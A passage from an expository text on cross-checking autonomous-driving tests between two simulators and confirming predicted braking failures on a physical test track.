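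Before comparing changed cars, the tester must check that the original car behaves the same way in both simulators. Suppose it slows at 8 m/s² in one and 7.6 m/s² in the other. With 18% more mass, it stops in time in the first and crashes in the second, even though the extra mass has the same effect in both simulators.

These comparisons do not show whether the simulators share an error. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone, but those failures occurred on a digital twin, which is itself a simulation. The studies of simulator disagreement described here also varied roads, traffic or pedestrians rather than the car, and did not try to reproduce the failures on a test track. Track tests are feasible, since the two driving systems in *SimFusion* already run on research vehicles,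 a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich.

A critical setting could first be tested on an empty track, without an obstacle. In the braking example, the tester could load the car with 143 kg, limit the brake pressure so that the brakes lose 9.5% of their force, and measure a few full stops. If the car slows at clearly more than 6.62 m/s², the predicted crash came from an error in the vehicle model. If it doesn't, the physical part of the prediction holds, and the tester would still need to check whether the real driving software starts braking at the same moment as in the simulator.
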